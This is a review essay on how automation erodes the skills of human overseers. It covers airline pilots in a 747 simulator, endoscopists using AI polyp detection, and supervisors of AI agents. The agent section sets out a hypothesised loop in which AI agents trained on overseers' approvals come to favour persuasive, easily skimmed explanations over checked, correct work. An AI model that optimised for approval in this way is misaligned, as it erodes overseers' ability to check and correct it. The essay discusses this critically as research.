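# Loss of operator expertise under automation: evidence from airline pilots and AI-assisted clinicians

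## How automation removes the practice that keeps a skill

When a machine takes over the routine part of a skilled job, the person who did it often stays on to supervise. An airline pilot sits at the controls while the autopilot flies. A doctor guides a camera through a patient's bowel while software searches the picture for growths. Airlines and hospitals rely on these people to put things right when the machine goes wrong. But people keep a skill by using it, and supervisors use it less. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983.

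A person overseeing an automated system must take over when it stops, such as when an autopilot disconnects or a hospital's software goes down. They must also catch its errors while it runs, such as an aircraft turning onto the wrong course or software missing a growth. Good results while the system is working are poor evidence that the person could take over. Gan and Gan (2026) observe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a person may perform better with a tool today while learning less from the work, and that a single test with the tool running cannot reveal this.

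Operators need unaided skill to take over from automation, and they may also need it to catch errors. Unaided skill is how well a person does the task with the automation off. Deskilling is a fall in this skill among people who work with automation, whether because they have forgotten how to do the task or because they still know how but no longer try as hard.

### What the cockpit systems do

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, they divide the pilot's work into two kinds of skill and match each to the equipment that now does it.

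Manual flying skills, which Casner and colleagues call hand-eye skills, are scanning the instruments and moving the controls. When these tasks are automated, the flight director calculates which control movements will bring the aircraft to the desired heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot and autothrottle make them.

The cognitive skills of flying are tracking the aircraft's position, deciding the next step, and recognising and diagnosing failures. The flight management computer does much of the navigating. Before departure, the pilots enter the whole route as a sequence of waypoints, courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then calculates bearings, distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, detects its arrival at each waypoint, resets the navigation equipment and starts the next leg. A separate alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies many kinds of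 failure and recommends how to respond.

A pilot can switch these systems off in stages. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, the pilot moves the controls but still follows the flight director's commands. Flying on "raw data" means turning off the flight director as well and reading height, speed and heading straight from the basic instruments. The flight management computer may still supply the route. Without it, the pilot navigates by radio beacons on the ground, resetting the equipment at each waypoint and tracking the flight's progress on a chart. So a pilot who regularly flies "by hand" may be practising only a small part of what flying without automation requires.

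### What the software does in a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera into the bowel and inspects the bowel lining for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, or precancerous growths, and removing them prevents cancers. Computer-aided detection (CADe) is AI that marks suspected polyps on the endoscopist's screen in real time.

CADe takes over much less of the job than an autopilot does, and its closest equivalent in the cockpit is the alerting system. The endoscopist still steers the camera, judges whether each mark is a real polyp and removes what needs removing, but no longer searches alone. An endoscopist who looks as hard as before and treats the marks as a second opinion may lose no practice at all, while one who waits for a mark to appear loses a good deal. An observer in the room might not be able to tell which of these the endoscopist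 is doing.

Hospitals measure how well endoscopists search the bowel by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. The measure is coarse because a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, and it depends on the patients as well as the doctor. It is useful because it is linked to later cancers. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes an analysis of 420,356 colonoscopies by 521 endoscopists in the Dutch screening programme, which Nanette van Roermund of Amsterdam University Medical Center presented at a conference that year. Her team divided the endoscopists into five groups by ADR and followed patients whose endoscopist had told them to return to screening only after ten years. Beyond the fourth year, patients of endoscopists in the four lower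 groups developed bowel cancer at 2.5 to 3.3 times the rate of patients in the top group, where endoscopists had an ADR above 66.8 per cent.

Those ratios come from only 138 cancers and do not fall steadily as ADR rises, so the finding is mainly a contrast between the top group and everyone else. They still support the idea that some cancers appearing years later grow from polyps that a doctor missed. The Dutch rates are not a guide to other clinics, because that programme starts with a stool test, which makes adenomas more common among the people who go on to colonoscopy. Its median ADR was 61.3 per cent, and the Polish centres where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a fall in unaided detection after AI was introduced started from less than half that.

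### Four problems that look alike

Gan and Gan distinguish three reasons an expert overseer may fail at either job: their competence has deteriorated, they defer to the aid, or they have not followed the current situation. People in training may fail for a fourth reason.

Skill decay is the loss of an acquired skill through lack of use. For example, a captain may have learned to navigate by radio beacons decades ago but relied on the flight management computer ever since. If the computer fails, the captain may be unable to fly the route, even when fully alert.

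Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing what it fails to flag, while it is running. For example, an endoscopist might move the camera past a flat polyp because the software didn't mark it. The doctor might have seen the polyp with the software off, so the doctor's unaided skill may be intact. Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

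Pilots can lose track of the situation when their attention drifts for a few minutes. A pilot who was thinking about a house move when the autopilot disconnected may not know which waypoint comes next, but may still fly well after a moment to look around. Psychologists call thought about something other than the flight "task-unrelated thought", and they measure it by asking pilots at intervals what is on their minds.

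Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the task throughout training. An endoscopist who has used computer-aided detection (CADe) since the first day of training may never have learned to search a bowel without it. A refresher course would not solve this problem, because it is designed to restore a skill the doctor has already learned.

A test with the automation off, announced in advance, separates some of these problems. Automation bias cannot affect the result because there is no output to defer to, and a person who flies unaided from the start has every reason to keep track of the flight. Poor performance would then point to skill decay or never-skilling, and only a record of the person's earlier performance could show which. Lowered effort could also explain it. The problems can also worsen one another, since a pilot who habitually stops following the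 flight loses practice at navigating.

### The older science of forgetting

Psychologists studied skill decay long before cockpits were computerised. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published the classic aviation experiment in 1971. Two groups learned instrument flying in a simulator, one with twice as much training as the other, and were tested again after four months without practice. Their memory for procedures had declined badly, but their control of the aircraft had declined too little to matter in flight, though some of the losses were statistically detectable. Casner and colleagues conclude that people need to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, while cognitive skills need frequent practice however well people first learned them. They see the same distinction in American flying rules, which let a pilot who has not flown for almost two years fly alone in good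 visibility but withdraw the right to fly on instruments after six months.

For the wider picture the standard source is Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a meta-analysis, that is, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. They began with 189 results, dropped 11 outliers and expressed each of the rest as an effect size:

d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

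A negative d means loss. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1 puts the average person at a level that only about 16 per cent of the group fell below when training ended. The pooled figures, by length of time without use, were these:

| Time without use | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
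| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Each row pools different studies of different tasks, so the column does not show how any one skill declines over time. This pooling is presumably why the loss appears larger after a week than after two months. The often-quoted figure of −1.4 after more than a year comes from the abstract; the table gives −1.27, based on three results. Half of the results concern gaps in practice of a week or less, and 88 per cent come from laboratories.

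The type of task made a clearer difference. Across all intervals, the average loss was −1.15 for cognitive tasks, which involve perception, problem solving and decisions, and −0.75 for physical tasks. That agrees with the flying experiment, though part of the gap may come from how the studies scored performance. Losses looked about three times as large in studies that scored accuracy (−1.00) as in those that scored speed (−0.32), and researchers scored accuracy in 95 of the 109 cognitive results but only 50 of the 69 physical ones. By a rough estimate, this imbalance would explain about a quarter of the gap.

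People retested in changed conditions lost far more skill (−2.07) than people retested in the setting where they had learned (−0.94), the largest difference Arthur and colleagues found. The first figure comes from only four results, but it still raises concern about relying on pilots to recall a simulator lesson in the middle of an emergency.

Later reviews have changed the estimated size of the loss more than its direction. A 2010 meta-analysis of training relevant to organisations, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a much smaller average loss (−0.38) and no clear linear relation with time. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, re-examined the literature up to 1998 and kept only skills that involve movement. For accuracy, the estimated loss within a week shrank to −0.13, while the loss after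 more than a year grew to −2.51, based on seven results. With newer studies added, the results showed a gradual decline. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which appears to be the journal version of Tatel's work, estimates that people lose half of what they gained from training after about six and a half months for accuracy and thirteen months for speed.

### Why overseers are a different case

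None of this research fits pilots and endoscopists well. The people in the 1971 experiment stopped flying altogether. Arthur and colleagues included only studies whose participants had gone for a period without using the skill, and they excluded studies in which people rehearsed it mentally, because they counted that as practice. An airline pilot flies every week, and an endoscopist may examine several patients in a day. Many also learned the work long before the automation arrived and did it unaided for years, whereas a typical participant in a forgetting study had only just been trained. Earlier reviewers thought such extra practice was the best protection against forgetting, but Arthur and colleagues had too few results to test this properly.

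Casner and colleagues point to two kinds of practice that the automated cockpit still allows. First, many airlines let pilots occasionally fly with the systems turned off. The clinical equivalent is planned work or simulation with the AI disabled. Second, pilots can practice while supervising the automation. When the flight management computer works out where to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation, and when it takes up a new course, they should look at the chart. These checks exercise much of the skill that the computer has replaced.

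Some evidence suggests that occasional practice slows the loss of a skill. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined by about 0.08 of a standard deviation a month overall, but by 0.06 where people had occasional chances to perform the task. Tatel found no such benefit for speed. Only a tenth of the accuracy results came from studies that allowed this practice, and those studies may have differed from the others in other ways.

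How well overseers keep their skills therefore depends largely on what they do with the attention that the machine frees. They may practise the delegated task less and put their attention into other parts of the work, which is called skill reallocation, or they may think about something else. Casner and colleagues reasoned that pilots who follow the computer's work closely should keep their cognitive skills in fair condition, but that those who "set it and forget it" could fly every week for years and still be as out of practice at navigating as someone who had stopped flying.

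## Three views of what automation does to its overseers

Nobody in this debate denies that automation takes practice away from the people who supervise it. The disagreement is about how much harm follows. Some researchers think automation weakens the judgement that supervision needs. Others reply that nobody has yet shown this in clinics, and that working beside AI may even teach doctors something. A third group accepts that some skill will be lost but thinks hospitals can manage the loss if they plan for it. Several of the people discussed below hold parts of more than one view.

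### Automation erodes the judgement that oversight needs

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic case. Her paper is mostly about industrial plants that operators run from a control room, with some examples from aircraft. An irony, as she used the word, is an outcome directly opposite to what people expected. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, yet they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

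1. Operators who no longer run the process must still watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. To take over, they need practised hands, knowledge of how the process behaves and a current picture of what it is doing.
3. Operators gain and keep all of these by running the process, which is what automation stops them doing.
4. Watching is no easier. People cannot stay alert for rare events, and they cannot check a computer's decisions as fast as the computer makes them.
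5. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.

Conclusion: automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone in active control of the process could do well.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots the other way. Bainbridge thought that an operator who had only watched for a long time might have become a beginner again, especially in the size and timing of adjustments. Clumsy corrections also make a fault harder to diagnose, because the operator cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the plant or from the correction.

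Knowledge instead fades because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves only by trying things and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operators of her day had mostly run their plants by hand before automation arrived, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Decades later, doctors began to call this problem never-skilling.

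Operators need time to build a picture of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. This problem does not depend on skill decay, since a fully practised operator would have the same trouble.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as they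 happen and can only ask whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is hard to see how human judgement that was too poor to make the decision could be good enough to approve it.

A more reliable machine makes all this worse. When alarms are rare, operators get little of the daily practice in controlling the process and thinking about it that frequent alarms would give them, and a long run without faults gives them less reason to watch. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore concluded, in what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training.

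Bainbridge's argument concerns how people cope with each failure, and it does not show that plants were safer without automation. Total harm also depends on how often the machine fails. If failures become ten times rarer but each does three times as much harm because operators handle it worse, total harm still falls by 70 per cent. She also did not measure how much skill operators had lost. Her paper reasons step by step and cites studies for some of the steps, and researchers have had to test the rest since.

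### From control rooms to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little human direction. Policymakers and companies often respond to worries about agents by promising to keep a human in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so this safeguard becomes less effective the longer people rely on it.

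Bainbridge's control-room operators had too little to look at, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow plans, reasoning and actions that it produces faster than anyone can read them. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the job finished and must keep approving steps before the agent will continue. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

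They also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Each task people hand over gives them one less chance to look for evidence, question an answer or work out an alternative. On this account, overseers eventually lose the ability to judge the work, and people who learn a task with an agent may never gain it.

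The new part of the argument is a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If a tired overseer approves a plan because the explanation reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident, easily skimmed explanations, which people check even less. Developers can cause this unintentionally whenever the approval they measure differs from what they want, which is correct work that someone has properly checked. A conventional autopilot has no such loop because it does not change in response to what its pilot accepts. The loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it potential and do not report a case in which anyone observed the whole cycle.

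Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. The second is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a person needs the same critical abilities to use an explanation, and that explanations can encourage misplaced trust. The third is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people intend, will not need supervision. They reply that no one has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human preferences cannot be relied on to produce them if the raters have stopped checking.

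Much of their evidence concerns things other than lost skill, including people's own reports of struggling to pay attention, studies of over-reliance while an AI is running, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. An overseer who has stopped reading approval requests might still spot an error if someone made them look. Errors get through whether the overseer has lost attention or skill, so the warning about human oversight stands, but the remedy would differ. A break or a change of task may restore attention but will not restore a forgotten skill.

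### The loss is unproven, and AI may teach

In medicine, the case for erosion relies heavily on the fall in unaided detection that Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported from four Polish centres. Sceptics argue that other things changed at the same time, and that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from that of AI. They conclude that deskilling is one of several possible explanations.

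Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this case in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), a collection of scientists' comments for journalists. He pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. New technology also tends to change working arrangements, which the study did not measure. He doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They might instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their work when the AI was off.

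If workload or reorganisation explained the decline, AI would not be to blame. But AI could have caused a change of habits, and patients would still have had a less thorough examination. On this last point, Osmani is questioning what kind of decline occurred.

Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, another contributor to the Science Media Centre collection, thought the study looked solid but shared some of these doubts. It covered a single AI system and experienced doctors who were interested in taking part, and the endoscopy department changed substantially partway through. Tucker noted that Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. He also described the finding as automation bias, a term that does not quite fit examinations done with the AI switched off.

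The Polish researchers, Budzyń and colleagues, are almost as cautious as their critics. They began by considering that exposure to AI might either train clinicians or deskill them. When other doctors wrote in about the results, the researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better studies to establish whether the effect was real.

A bolder version of this view holds that AI improves unaided skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an *Endoscopy* editorial whose first author is Pieter Sinonquel of University Hospitals Leuven, defends it using a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues (2025). Endoscopists in the study used CADe in some examinations but not others. Those who detected adenomas well at the start kept improving in examinations without AI, while weaker detectors neither improved nor declined. The editorial compares CADe to satellite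 navigation, which only helps someone who can drive, and concludes that it can serve as a learning aid for people who already search well.

The editorial does not explain in detail how the learning would work. One plausible account is that a mark sometimes shows a skilled endoscopist a polyp they were about to overlook, and they remember its appearance the next time they work alone. A weaker endoscopist might remove the same polyp without learning why they had missed it.

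The editorial overstates the Japanese results in calling them the "first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. The paper reports that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the CADe system on the research team. The researchers did not assign patients to AI at random, and three more years of experience could account for some of the improvement. The Polish study also lacked randomisation, so that limitation counts against both.

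Critics have also questioned whether the endoscopists learned to look for the right things. A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese data doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the examinations without AI. It suggests that the AI's marks may draw attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. This concerns how doctors perform with the AI running, so it is not evidence of deskilling. But ADR does not account for an adenoma's size, so a doctor's ADR could rise while the doctor got worse at finding dangerous growths.

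### Some loss is acceptable if hospitals manage it

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, take the decline more or less at face value and object to the alarm about it. They separate automation bias from skill reallocation, and their argument about reallocation can be set out like this:

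1. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere.
2. The work they turn to can be worth more to the patient. An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning each frame might spend more on exposing hidden stretches of the bowel lining, telling important growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next.
3. This becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need if the AI is missing, working badly or misleading them.
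4. Hospitals can preserve those abilities.

Conclusion: where good evidence shows that AI helps, hospitals should keep it and redesign the work around it.

For the redesign, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately track each team's performance with and without AI. They also recommend practice without AI, training in how AI works, and displays that show how uncertain the software is and what in the image prompted a mark.

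The second premise is the weak one. Van de Sande and colleagues write that the Polish study shows skill reallocation already happening, but that study measured how often doctors found adenomas, not where their attention went. Its results are compatible with doctors practising their search less, but don't show that they did anything more useful instead. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when AI was on, and take this to mean that the doctors were waiting for marks to appear.

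Even so, there is a case for accepting some loss, because AI helps while it is running. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a large study of US veterans' hospitals that found higher detection with AI whatever the endoscopist's skill. Suppose that, compared with the time before AI, the detection rate is g percentage points higher when the AI is on and l points lower when it is off. If doctors use AI in a share a of their examinations, the overall change is

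a × g − (1 − a) × l

which is positive whenever a is greater than l ÷ (g + l). With a gain and a loss of equal size, patients as a group come out ahead once AI runs in more than half of examinations. A hospital that uses it nearly always could tolerate a large fall in unaided skill and still find more adenomas than before.

That sum leaves out the AI's own mistakes. Tucker told the Science Media Centre that one person may ask who cares about the doctors' skill if more cancer is identified, while another may answer that a biased AI could repeat its errors on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. A fault in widely used software can affect far more patients than one doctor's blind spots, because every hospital that runs the software is exposed to it.

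### Wachter's question and Ahmad's reply

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, has asked most bluntly whether the loss matters. Rosenbluth's New York Times article *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) quotes him on the big question raised by the Polish result: "So what? Is that important?" Technology has made many skills obsolete without hurting anyone. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which doctors in the 1700s commonly did. In *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* (2026), published by the Association of American Medical Colleges, Wachter gave the example that he can no longer read a map and thinks that is fine.

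Wachter nonetheless told Ford, in *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, that the risk is real and that keeping a doctor in the loop will be essential for the foreseeable future. A doctor who has come to depend on AI may take a job at a hospital that does not yet have it. Wachter also doubted that doctors would notice their own decline, which is a reason for hospitals to measure it. He has suggested regular checks like those for airline pilots, and AI systems that occasionally give a wrong answer on purpose, just as IT departments send fake phishing emails to test their staff. He favors going ahead anyway because he considers American healthcare bad enough that refusing AI would itself do harm.

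Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital London, wrote the commentary that accompanied the Polish study. He found the study more convincing than Osmani did, and in a passage quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* he called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. In Rosenbluth's article, he responds to the stethoscope example by arguing that AI needs human supervision for as long as people use it. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can drift as the world changes. Even a change in overhead lighting can skew its results. Doctors are there to protect patients when that happens, and Ahmad asked, "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?"

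The comparison with older tools fails here because CADe's output is itself a judgement, that a patch of tissue may be a polyp, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. A stethoscope only carries sound to the doctor, who decides what it means. Doctors who lose the skill of listening without a stethoscope are no worse at using one, but doctors who lose the skill of finding polyps could well become worse at noticing that the software has missed one.

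This is only a possibility, though, because Ahmad's reply assumes that doctors catch an AI's errors with the same skill they would need to do the work without it. Some errors may be caught in other ways. For example, a hospital might discover that new lighting had impaired the software by comparing detection figures with and without AI, even if no doctor had noticed a missed polyp. Van de Sande and colleagues have asked for both figures, though for a different purpose. Such monitoring would come too late for the patient being examined, and the comparison would be of little use if the unaided figure had also fallen.

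### The questions that divide them

Proponents of each view could accept much of what the others say. Their remedies are also similar. Bainbridge suggested that operators spend a short period of each shift in hands-on control, and Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to regularly do their underlying work without AI. Proponents of the three views disagree on six questions, most of which evidence could settle.

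1. Which skills fade? Bainbridge expected both manual control and knowledge to suffer. Casner and colleagues (2014) separated the two in airline pilots, who might keep one and lose the other. It matters a great deal whether the skills that go are like Wachter's map reading or are the ones a person needs in an emergency.

2. Is the clinical decline real? Budzyń and colleagues found a fall in unaided detection, and Okumura and colleagues found none. Neither study was randomised. If workload explains the Polish result, the clinical case for erosion loses its main support, though Bainbridge's argument about control rooms would be untouched.

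3. Have doctors lost skill, or do they pay less attention? Osmani suspected a change of habits. Ahmad suggested to Rosenbluth that months of relying on a helper might have weakened the mental stamina that careful inspection takes, which falls somewhere between the two. A doctor who has merely relaxed may recover after a warning, while one who has forgotten how to search needs retraining.

4. Does unaided skill catch an AI's errors? Ahmad's reply to Wachter depends on it. Bainbridge gave a reason for doubt, since even a skilled operator may be unable to check a computer that works faster and weighs more factors. If she is right about that, preserving the skill would prepare people to take over but would do less to help them supervise.

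5. Do newcomers acquire the skill at all? The Polish study followed experienced doctors and the Japanese one included no beginners, so neither can answer this. Wachter has said that medical students should ask which old things they no longer need to learn, as AAMC reported ahead of its 2026 annual meeting. Someone has to answer before those students qualify, and a wrong answer would be hard to correct once the doctors who trained without AI have retired.

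6. Does practice preserve the skill at a bearable cost? The case for managing the loss fails if it does not. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that there is no established solution to deskilling at present. Working with the AI off may also mean finding fewer adenomas that day, so patients would bear part of the cost unless the practice took place on a simulator. And if Bainbridge's final irony holds, the bill for training will grow as the machines get better.

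## Which flying skills fade in automated cockpits

Casner and colleagues tested which skills 16 airline pilots had kept by putting them in a simulator and switching off the automation one system at a time. They concluded that the pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but that many lost track of where it was and what should happen next. Other researchers have measured hand flying more precisely and found that hand-flying skills also decline among pilots who seldom use them.

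### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

All 16 pilots flew the Boeing 747-400 for American carriers, seven as captains and nine as first officers. They averaged 17,844 hours of flying, 623 of them in the past year. They had spent 73 per cent of their hours in aircraft with a flight management computer and 89 per cent in aircraft with a flight director. They volunteered for the study and received hourly pay.

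The experiment took each pilot about five hours. The simulated flights went to Memphis because most of the pilots had never flown there. A second pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat. He carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out problems or suggest solutions. The results therefore show what individual pilots can do alone, and a normal crew of two might catch some of the errors.

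Before flying, all 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in flying on raw data and navigating by radio beacon. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to keep their skills sharp. Only two also practised with the flight director off, and none practised navigating by beacon alone. If skills faded only through disuse, raw-data flying and beacon navigation should have declined about equally.

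### Flying by hand

In the hand-flying tests, the flight management computer still supplied the route. The pilots flew the arrival, which is the descent towards the airport, once on autopilot, once by hand with the flight director, and once by hand on raw data. They flew the approach to the runway and a missed approach, which is the climb away when a pilot decides not to land, only by hand. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle on the course indicator reached the end of its scale.

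The table adds together the course, speed and altitude assignments that the pilots missed.

| Phase of flight | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 | 16 of 144 | 13 of 144 |
| Approach | not flown | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 |
| Missed approach | not flown | 3 of 64 | 15 of 64 |

The approaches went well. Even on raw data, the pilots made only one large deviation from the radio beam marking the runway's centre line and two from the beam marking the angle of descent. They quickly noticed and climbed away to try again.

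The pilots were less accurate on the arrivals, where they missed about one assigned altitude in ten when flying by hand, by an average of more than 700 feet. Casner and colleagues suspect the cause was a problem with the autothrottle, or with the pilots' understanding of how it works when the autopilot is off. That explanation fits the flights with the flight director better than the raw-data flights, in which pilots set the thrust themselves. The differences between conditions on the arrival and approach were not statistically significant, but with 16 pilots the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

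The missed approach produced the most errors, and here the paper contradicts itself. In the text, Casner and colleagues write that pilots were more likely to stray from their assigned speed when they had the flight director than when they flew on raw data. Their table has it the other way round, with 2 speed errors in 32 with the flight director and 12 in 32, or 38 per cent, on raw data. The counts themselves seem sound, because they reproduce the odds ratio of 9.0 given in the text:

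(12 ÷ 20) ÷ (2 ÷ 30) = 9.0

Only the labels are in doubt. The table is easier to believe because raw-data flying is harder, and the researchers' own explanation is that this busy phase overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control. Werfelman (2015) reprints both versions in *Use It or Lose It*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, without noting the conflict.

If the table is right, pilots flying on raw data missed more than a third of their speed targets in the busiest part of the flight. Casner and colleagues call the weaknesses in hand flying "rustiness" and judge the skill largely intact. That seems fair for an ordinary approach but rather generous for a missed approach.

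### Navigating without the computer

For the navigation test, Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and its map, so the pilots had to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons and paper charts. The researchers scored eight tasks.

| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
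| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the test without an error. Nearly all could work the equipment, with 15 able to tune a beacon and 15 able to fly to it. Most of the trouble came afterwards, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. The altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet.

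At the missed approach point, a pilot who still cannot see the runway must abandon the landing and climb away. Four pilots had not set the approach course printed on their chart, and they passed at least two nautical miles east of the point. Another three announced that they had reached it when they were at least three miles short of it or past it. Six pilots then climbed away on the wrong heading. Three went below the lowest altitude the approach allowed.

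The figure of 7 in 16 depends partly on how the researchers counted. They set a threshold of three miles but included the four pilots who were off by "2 NM or more". Those four also appear twice in the table, because they set the wrong course and so ended up in the wrong place. Even so, 15 of the 16 experienced pilots made at least one significant error on a task they had all once trained for.

Navigation errors were not much more common than hand-flying errors, but they can be harder to notice. The pilots made errors in 17 per cent of the navigation tasks, compared with 10 per cent of the raw-data flying assignments and 23 per cent of those on the raw-data missed approach. A pilot who is 12 knots too fast can see it at the next glance and correct it, while one who is miles from the right place and does not know it may carry on confidently. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to build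 a picture of the situation, rely on it and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". The problems that worried his team were in this kind of work.

### Noticing a failure and working out what it is

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument failures, after disabling the alerting system's warnings without telling the pilots. In one test the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in another the pilot's heading indicator was wrong. Correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit both times. In the last test, the researchers blocked the system that senses outside air pressure, so every airspeed indicator gave false readings.

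| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Flew into trouble | 12 left their altitude | 6 left their heading | 15 approached a stall |

Nearly every pilot noticed each failure, but to notice one, a pilot only has to see that something looks odd. To diagnose a faulty altimeter, the pilot must compare it with the others and decide which one to trust. The alerting system normally does this, so pilots get little practice at it. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude, and 7 of the 11 who did check also left theirs.

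Diagnosing the altimeter failure did not always keep pilots at their altitude either. Thirteen pilots diagnosed it and 12 left their altitude, so at least nine did both. They may have diagnosed the failure only after the aircraft had strayed.

The false airspeed readings showed this most clearly. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, which can happen when it flies too slowly. The 747 warns of an approaching stall with a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed the airspeed problem, and 15 followed the false readings until the stick shaker went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before resolving the problem, while the rest had between 4 and 13.

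Only 9 of the 16 pilots diagnosed the heading failure, which contradicts Werfelman's description of it as the easiest of the three to diagnose.

Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not teach a pilot how to investigate an unfamiliar one.

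### Where the pilots' minds were

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. The last answer counted as task-unrelated thought.

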